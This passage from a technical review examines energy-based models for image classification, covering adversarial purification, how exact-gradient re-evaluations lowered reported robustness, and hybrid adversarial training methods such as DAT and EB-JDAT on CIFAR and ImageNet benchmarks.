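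Yoon and colleagues explain that the noise "screens out" the much smaller perturbation, which is true of a single colour value but not of the image as a whole. The noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the attacker's budget of 8/255. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74 in L2 norm, while the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the shift is seven times the noise. The small changes add up, as aligned changes do inside an RBM's hidden unit.

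This also limits the formal guarantee Yoon and colleagues offer. Adding random noise and averaging the results can certify that no change within a certain L2 distance alters the label. Certifying an L2 distance of 1.74 with noise of 0.25 would require that wrong labels appear in fewer than about one in 500 billion noisy runs. Yoon and colleagues sampled 100 runs per image, so their certificates cover much smaller L2 changes and cannot support the L-infinity result.

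The results also showed signs of gradient masking. When they left out the initial noise, the method kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. With the noise, averaging the attack over 50 draws instead of 15 lowered robust accuracy from 70.01% to 67.60%, so the reported attack had not reached full strength. They also defined an attack that uses exact gradients through the whole purification, but their CIFAR-10 results do not include it.

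The method did repair random damage well, raising the classifier's accuracy from 42% to about 85% on photographs with several kinds of noise. The length of the score vector could also be used to detect attacks, because most attacked images had longer scores than natural ones. Skipping most of the noise the method normally adds when no attack was detected raised clean accuracy to 95.74% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 69.85%. However, the detector worked poorly on attacks that included the score in their objective, and an attacker who knew about the detector would use one of those.

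### Purification as a test of samplers

How well a purifier works should depend on how well its energy-based model was trained, and hence on the sampling used in training. Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, therefore propose using purification to rate samplers. They trained five energy-based models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the number of Langevin steps per training update, from 50 to 200. They then attacked 1,000 photographs and cleaned them with each model, again using 1,500 steps and 150 chains.

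Models trained with more steps restored more of the correct labels, and the classifier's confidence after cleaning matched its accuracy more closely. Crum and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that matching the classifier's original accuracy on clean images would take 553 steps per update at a budget of 8/255. Training with even 450 steps would take more than three days on one data-centre graphics card.

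Crum and colleagues base their argument for quantum hardware on the amount of computation this sampling requires. A proposed quantum algorithm samples from continuous energy functions with exponentially less computation to reach a given precision. It could be useful if better sampling in training makes models more robust. However, the computation it needs grows with the seventh power of the number of dimensions $d$, compared with the third power for the classical method. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, the additional factor $d^4$ is about $9 \times 10^{13}$, ignoring constants. Crum and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that many image generators work on compressed codes with a few hundred dimensions. They also estimate that a quantum read-only memory acting on 3,072 numbers of 16 bits each, one for every colour value of the image, would need about 2.5 million qubits,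 including those for error correction.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. Most of the attacks did not take the purifier into account, and only one model was trained per setting, so it is unclear how much results vary between training runs. Under BPDA with averaging, accuracy fell substantially, though models trained with more steps still did better. Their accuracy before the attack was also higher, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from better classification after sampling.

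Crum and colleagues also write that the quantum sampler could replace Langevin sampling both in training and when the model is in use. For purification, the replacement makes sense only in training. Purification works only because its chains stop before they converge, so the cleaned image still depends on the attacked one. A perfect sampler would return an image unrelated to its input, and the classifier could do no better than guess.

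### What exact gradients revealed

BPDA becomes a worse approximation as a purifier takes more steps, a problem that Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out for iterative defences in general. For a Langevin chain, the exact gradient passes backwards through each step as

$$\nabla_{x_k} L = \Big(I - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 E(x_k)\Big)\,\nabla_{x_{k+1}} L,$$

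where $\nabla^2 E$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. BPDA replaces the product of all 1,500 matrices with the identity $I$. Suppose each step multiplies changes in one direction by 0.999 and changes in another by 1.001. After 1,500 steps the factors are 0.22 and 4.5. BPDA treats both as 1, so the attacker spends as much effort on a direction the purifier suppresses as on one it amplifies twenty times more.

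Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt the image or the model at test time, and found all nine less robust than originally reported. For the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. The new attack averaged over the purifier's randomness and, unlike most of the other attacks in the study, did not use BPDA. The purifier still improved on the bare classifier, which had 0% robust accuracy, but classifying an image took 176 times as long. Croce and colleagues did not test the long Langevin runs of Hill and colleagues, so the original score for that defence remained unrevised for longer.

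Researchers had meanwhile turned to diffusion models, which extend the idea of a learned score to a range of noise levels. DiffPure, a purifier from 2022, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its original evaluation reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, examined how researchers had tested such purifiers and recommended a more reliable procedure. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, describe the main technique in that procedure as a surrogate process, in which the attacker differentiates through a shorter version of the diffusion process. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later experiments showed that the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated.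 *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients, many random draws and many attack steps, and measured 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure.

Memory had been the main obstacle to exact gradients. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every step, which takes too much memory for a long chain. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store only the image and the noise at each step and recompute the rest while working backwards. For a CIFAR-10 image with 32-bit values, 1,500 intermediate images take only about 18 megabytes, and the noise takes the same amount. The method needs more computation because it runs each step twice.

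Hill, the lead author of the 2020 defence, took part in this re-evaluation. An attack at 8/255 using exact gradients averaged over 20 chains reduced the accuracy of Smooth EBM, an energy-based purifier, from 85.69% to 6.08%. The percentages fit a sample of 510 photographs, which would give the 6.08% figure a standard error of about one point. Averaging 50 chains at classification time instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 72.16% to 85.69%, but it did not help under attack, where accuracy went from 7.84% to 6.08%.

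Du and colleagues do not present Smooth EBM as the 2020 model itself, so the fall from 54.90% to 6.08% is not a direct re-test. The clean accuracies are within two points of each other, and both defences use Langevin sampling in front of an ordinary classifier. It would be surprising if the 2020 model kept anything like 54.90% under the same attack. The main results compare as follows:

| Purifier | Type of model | Robust accuracy first reported | Later robust accuracy |
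|---|---|---|---|
| Long Langevin runs | Energy network | 54.90% | 6.08% for a similar purifier |
| Short runs after added noise | Score network | 69.71% | 33.7% |
| DiffPure | Diffusion model | 70.64% | 45.83% |

In the tests by Du and colleagues, two diffusion purifiers kept 42.75% and 35.29%, far more than the energy-based one. One reason could be the large amount of noise that diffusion purifiers add before cleaning, since this step made a large difference in the work of Yoon and colleagues. The three kinds of purifier also use different networks and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

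Careless testing can also make a defence look too weak. If an evaluator stops at the first wrong label from a random purifier, some of the recorded failures are due to chance. Under an earlier attack, a diffusion purifier had a reported robust accuracy of 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged 50 purified copies of each image, they measured 61.57%. Their own attack reduced the figure to 42.75% under the same averaging. The purifier was therefore weaker than its designers had claimed, but the earlier attack had not properly shown this.

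*PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a score-based purifier with no hidden randomness, so an attacker can reproduce its output exactly. However, the adaptive attack in the paper's evaluation is BPDA, which only approximates the gradient, run for 20 or 200 steps. An attack using exact gradients might succeed where more BPDA steps would fail, so the reported robust accuracy is best read as a loose upper limit.

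Even with exact gradients, an attack that stops too early can make a purifier look more robust than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on screenshots of web pages that AI agents use to decide what to do. Continuing the attack to 180 steps lowered the accuracy of one purifier by 2.5 percentage points and that of another by 15. This check used only 20 pages, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

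Yeh and colleagues' purifier can send an image through two diffusion processes, partly so that adaptive attacks require more computation. This may deter an attacker with little computing power, but the defender must do the extra processing on every image, attacked or not. An attacker who needs only one successful image can spend much longer on it.

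## Adversarial training of energy-based models

Purifiers lost much of their reported robustness once evaluators attacked them with better gradients. Adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself, resembles energy-based training closely enough that several teams have combined the two. The combined models are far more robust than JEM, but most of that robustness seems to come from the adversarial training rather than the energy function.

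### Two searches and two corrections

Both methods search for an input that exposes a fault in the model, then correct the model at that input. Let $\hat x$ be an image that energy-based training finds and $\tilde x$ an attacked copy of a photograph with true label $y$. With JEM's energies, and leaving out PGD's sign function and projection, the search steps are

$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x - \eta\nabla_x E(\hat x) + \text{noise},$$

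$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x - \eta\nabla_x E(\tilde x) + \eta\nabla_x E(\tilde x,y).$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, point out that an adversarial attack step and a Langevin sampling step share the term that lowers the image's marginal energy. Only the attack also raises the joint energy of the image and its true label, which drives the image away from its class. The attack starts at a real photograph and stays within a perturbation budget, while a Langevin chain can start from noise and move without that limit.

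The model is then corrected by gradient descent on its weights, which reduces

$$E(x) - E(\hat x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad E(\tilde x,y) - E(\tilde x).$$

The attacked cat image from the JEM section has logits of 5 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". If a Langevin chain had produced this image, energy-based training would push the "dog" logit down with a strength of 0.999 and barely change the others. Adversarial training pushes the "dog" logit down just as hard, but it also pushes the "cat" logit up with a strength of 0.999.

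Adversarial training, however, has no more direct control over the marginal energy than ordinary training does, because its upward and downward pushes cancel. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* reports measurements consistent with this. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, attacks raised the joint energy of an image and its true label, and weight updates lowered it again, but the updates' effect on the marginal energy fluctuated around zero. Adversarial training therefore flattens the joint energy around each image without training the model to estimate how probable the image is.

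That flatness may explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images and ordinary classifiers can't. In the same study, classifiers trained with strong random noise also produced recognisable but poor images of cars, birds and ships. Random noise finds high-energy neighbours inefficiently, whereas an attack finds them directly.

Wang and colleagues go further and derive adversarial training from maximum likelihood. The gradient of $\log p(x,y)$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ compares a real pair $(x,y)$ with a pair $(\hat x,\hat y)$ sampled from the model. Adding and subtracting the energy of the mixed pair $(\hat x,y)$ splits it into

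$$\big[\nabla_\theta E(\hat x,y) - \nabla_\theta E(x,y)\big] + \big[\nabla_\theta E(\hat x,\hat y) - \nabla_\theta E(\hat x,y)\big].$$

The right-hand bracket, averaged over $\hat y$, equals $\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid \hat x)$, which is the gradient that adversarial training follows if $\hat x$ is an attacked image. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a biased form of maximum likelihood.

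The algebra is exact, but it does not fully support the interpretation. In likelihood training, $\hat x$ is unrelated to $x$, so a sampled truck may be paired with the label "cat". The right-hand bracket then pushes the predictions for sampled images towards the overall label frequencies rather than a correct label. Adversarial training instead pairs each attacked image with the label of the photograph it came from. The left-hand bracket would work against robustness, because it lowers the energy of the real pair and raises that of the mixed one, which widens the gap between a photograph and its attacked copy. Standard adversarial training leaves this bracket out. TRADES, a variant, instead penalises differences between the predictions for the two images.

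### Early combinations

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* also proposes a combined method, Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT). Its attack takes a single step that raises only the joint energy with the true label. This attack is about as damaging as the usual one, since the two left an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 0.11% and 0.12% accuracy. JEAT trains the classifier on the attacked images and applies JEM's energy term to them, reducing $E(\tilde x) - E(\hat x)$.

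*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* reports 30.55% accuracy for JEAT and 6.11% for the released JEM under 20-step PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. JEAT's clean accuracy was 85.16%, nearly eight points below JEM's. Standard adversarial training usually keeps accuracy above 50% at this budget, so JEAT was more robust than JEM but less robust than a typical adversarially trained classifier.

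In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) trained JEM++, a faster and more stable version of JEM, on attacked images. This made training steadier and improved the generated images. They also claim better robustness but report no accuracy under attack.

### Learning the support of the data

Langevin sampling is a main source of JEM's instability, and a PGD attack can replace it. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022), Yin, Li and Rohde studied binary adversarial training, which needs no class labels. The method starts from unrelated images and uses PGD to make each one look as real as possible to the current network. The network then learns to tell these altered images from real ones. If $\sigma(-E(x))$ is the network's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, each update lowers the energy of real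 images $x$ with weight $1-\sigma(-E(x))$ and raises the energy of altered images $\tilde x$ with weight $\sigma(-E(\tilde x))$. In ordinary energy-based training, both weights are 1.

The weights limit how far training pushes an image's energy. A real image with an energy of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while one with an energy of -5 has a weight of 0.007. When Knopov's JEMs collapsed, the average energy of the sampled images jumped to about 38. Under the binary loss, an altered image with that energy would have almost no influence on the model's parameters.

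Binary adversarial training teaches the model the support of the data, the region where real images occur, but not how probable each image is. Likelihood training stops when the model's samples match the data, whereas binary adversarial training stops only when the energy is 0 throughout the support. Yin and colleagues prove that, with a perfect and unlimited search, the best network gives real images a probability of exactly one half of being real and all others at most one half. If one real image is 1,000 times as probable as another, a true density model gives it an energy lower by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, but this network gives both an energy of 0.

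A detector based on this energy therefore cannot tell rare images from common ones. It could still reject images outside the support, but the "at most one half" condition allows some of them to have the same energy as a real image. The search may also miss regions that an attacker might find. In a two-dimensional test, Yin and colleagues started every search from one corner, and the trained model still had false low-energy regions that no search had reached. Varied starting images reduce this risk, and for CIFAR-10 the team took them from a collection of 80 million small photographs.

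### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, built this binary method into JEM. Their Dual Adversarial Training (DAT) minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\log p(y \mid \tilde x),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sigma(-E(x)) - \log\big(1-\sigma(-E(\hat x))\big).$$

The classification loss uses standard adversarial training, with $\tilde x$ kept within a small distance of a photograph. For the energy loss, $\hat x$ starts as an unrelated image and moves toward lower energy in steps of fixed length, with no noise and no set limit on the total distance. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives the step length for CIFAR-10 as 0.1 in L2 norm, so 40 steps can move an image by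 at most 4. In practice, the search uses a randomly chosen label and lowers the joint energy of the image and that label, because searches on the marginal energy often diverged.

The network trains first on the classification loss alone, then on both losses. An existing adversarially trained network can replace the first stage. In the second stage, Yin and colleagues freeze the averages that batch normalisation uses to rescale activations. Otherwise, those averages would drift as the search produced different images, changing the energy function.

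Adversarial training also makes the energy part easier to train. Reducing the loss at the worst point near a photograph discourages steep slopes there. The team measured the slopes of the logits and found that they stayed bounded with adversarial training and exploded without it. None of the DAT runs diverged, but all four of Knopov's JEMs collapsed.

The next table compares DAT with standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

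| Data and network | Training | Clean | Robust | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, 40 steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, 45 steps | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | Standard adversarial | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
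| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | DAT, 30 steps | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Standard adversarial | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | DAT, 110 steps | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

In most of these comparisons, the energy loss greatly improves the generated images and leaves robust accuracy about the same as under standard adversarial training. ConvNeXt-L gains 23 points of robust accuracy, probably because it was trained against L2 attacks, which the test used, while its baseline was trained against L-infinity attacks of 4/255.

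The better images came with a loss of up to 6.8 points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, lengthening the search from 40 to 50 steps further improved the FID, to 7.57, but lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about a point. The unrelated starting images are useful but not essential, since DAT can also start its searches from random noise. In their conference slides, Yin and colleagues give an FID of 13.72 for that version, still well below JEM's.

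A large targeted attack on DAT tends to turn a photograph into a plausible picture of the target class, much as attacks on high-power dense memories produced a faint second digit. With a change of 4 in L2 norm, DAT gave the target class about 89% confidence. Such pictures make DAT's decisions easier to interpret, but DAT is still vulnerable to small attacks. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 16 points with changes of at most 0.5 in L2 norm.

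DAT was also generally worse at recognising unfamiliar images than RATIO, another variant of adversarial training, so an energy function that generates good images is not necessarily the best one for detecting unfamiliar images. RATIO alters unrelated images to make the classifier confident about them, then trains the classifier to be less confident about the altered images.

### Closing the energy gap

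Jiang and colleagues tried to make the energy function itself a source of robustness. They measured how much a PGD attack changed the energy of each CIFAR-10 photograph and found smaller changes in more robust models:

| Model | Mean energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
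| Standard adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

Their own method, Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training (EB-JDAT), treats the photograph, its attacked copy and the label as one joint observation:

$$\log p(x,\tilde x,y) = \log p(y \mid \tilde x,x) + \log p(\tilde x \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

The label term is standard adversarial training, and the $p(x)$ term is JEM's. For the middle term, EB-JDAT searches for a high-energy neighbour of each photograph and then trains the gap away:

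$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\big(E(\tilde x \mid x) - E(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde x$ stays within 8/255 of $x$ in L-infinity norm. The search takes five steps that raise the joint energy with the true label.

This objective is closer to JEAT's than it looks. JEM's term reduces $E(x) - E(\hat x)$, and the gap term reduces $E(\tilde x) - E(x)$, if the conditional energy is simply the network's energy for the attacked image. EB-JDAT gives the two terms equal weight, so the energy of the clean photograph cancels and leaves

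$$E(\tilde x) - E(\hat x),$$

which is JEAT's energy term. (The printed gradients of the two terms have inconsistent signs, so this calculation takes each in the direction that the text describes.) Jiang and colleagues credit their advantage over JEAT to modelling clean and attacked images jointly. The cancellation suggests other causes, such as the five-step search in place of JEAT's single step, or the improved versions of JEM on which they built.

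### How EB-JDAT compares with the leaderboard

In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues report accuracies under AutoAttack of 68.76% on CIFAR-10, 35.63% on CIFAR-100 and 32.40% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The CIFAR-10 figure appears to be a mistake. In their detailed results, 68.76% is the accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.12% averaged over three runs, or 66.30% in another comparison. They also claim in the introduction to lead the best adversarially trained rival, which scored 55.52%, by 10.78 points, which matches the 66.30% figure.

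RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists three RobustBench entries: 71.1% for Peng and colleagues, 70.7% for Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one above) and 66.1% for Gowal and colleagues. EB-JDAT would be about five points behind the best of these, but all three use WRN-70-16, a network with about seven times as many parameters as EB-JDAT's WRN-28-10.

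Extra training data matter too. With a network of EB-JDAT's size and a million generated images, Wang's method reached 63.35% on CIFAR-10, and Gowal's reached 63.38% with 100 million. EB-JDAT used no extra images and trained in about 67 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with an estimated 1,438 hours for Wang's method. EB-JDAT's lead disappears on CIFAR-100, where it scored 35.63% and Wang's method scored 35.65%.

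DAT's 75.75% is not comparable with the other figures here because its perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 2.3/255. The choice of limit made a large difference for JEM, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.5% at the same L2 limit but only 4.28% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

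### Does a small gap cause robustness?

Among the six models in the energy table, those with smaller energy gaps always have higher accuracy. But the gap is not independent evidence of robustness, because it and the accuracy come from the same kind of attack. An attack that fails to find a damaging change will usually leave the energy nearly unchanged, whether it failed because the model is robust or because the model's gradients are useless.

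A small gap doesn't make a classifier robust by itself either. Dividing every logit by 12 also divides every joint energy by 12, without changing the predicted label. For the standard classifier, this would shrink the gap from 10.18 to 0.85, smaller than EB-JDAT's, but the classifier would still misclassify every image it misclassified before. Robustness depends on the gap relative to the margin between the true label and its rivals. If no attack within the budget can move any logit by more than $g$, the prediction stays correct as long as that margin exceeds $2g$.

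Jiang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they removed the energy terms from the version of EB-JDAT built on JEM++:

| Energy terms | Clean | AutoAttack | FID | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | Collapsed at epoch 41 |
| Gap term only | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | Stable |
| Gap term and JEM's term | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | Stable |

Adding the gap term raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points. Part of that gain could come from longer training, since the version without the term collapsed before the planned 100 epochs. Halving the gap term's weight in the full model lowered robust accuracy by only half a point. The term helps with stability and image quality, but a small energy gap seems to accompany robustness more than it causes it.

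The most puzzling result is in the top row, which Jiang and colleagues describe as standard adversarial training. This version scored 62.96%, over seven points above the best of the nine adversarially trained rivals they tested on the same architecture. About four fifths of the full method's lead over those rivals was therefore present before either energy term was added. For comparison, RobustBench gives 59.53% for a model by Carmon and colleagues, which has the same architecture and trained on extra data, according to older leaderboard rows in *Initial Query*. Either the training recipe has an unexplained strength or the attacks were weaker than usual on this family of models.

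### Signs of a weak test

Jiang and colleagues checked the JEM++ version for gradient masking, and some of the results are reassuring. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, from 80.28% at 4/255 to 30.63% at 16/255 and 2.29% at 32/255. Square, the attack that uses no gradients, was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, leaving 70.72% accuracy at 8/255, as expected if the gradients are not masked.

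The model kept 90.52% accuracy under FAB, AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful change. This is slightly higher than its reported accuracy on clean images, so FAB fooled the model on almost no images. One of AutoAttack's PGD versions reduced accuracy to 64.46% with the same limit on the size of the change, so successful changes existed for about a quarter of the images, and FAB's search must have missed them.

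The total for this version of EB-JDAT is also too high. The combined accuracy cannot exceed 64.46%, the lowest of the four results, but the reported totals are 64.61% and 64.78%, so the breakdown must come from a different run or different images. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points more than 20-step PGD did for eight of the nine competing methods, while the difference for this version of EB-JDAT was 0.1 points.

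EB-JDAT kept 64.46% accuracy when the attacker used the model's own gradients, but only 39.06% on PGD images transferred from a separate adversarially trained network. If both tests used a budget of 8/255, this gap would be strong evidence of gradient masking. Jiang and colleagues do not state the budget of the transferred attacks. A larger budget is the more likely explanation, because TRADES shows the same pattern, with 56.10% accuracy under direct attacks and 22.57% under transferred ones.

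A re-test by another team could resolve most of this, and the code is public. It should repeat the transferred attacks at exactly 8/255 and include images made against the version without energy terms, which is probably the most similar model available. It should also use an attack suited to how EB-JDAT trains. The training search raises the joint energy with the true label, which means that it only lowers the true label's logit. An adaptive attacker would instead take each wrong label $k$ in turn and maximise

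$$f(\tilde x)[k] - f(\tilde x)[y]$$

from many random starts, counting the image as fooled if any attempt succeeds. This attack can win by raising a rival logit while the true one barely moves, a kind of change that the search for high-energy neighbours has no reason to find.
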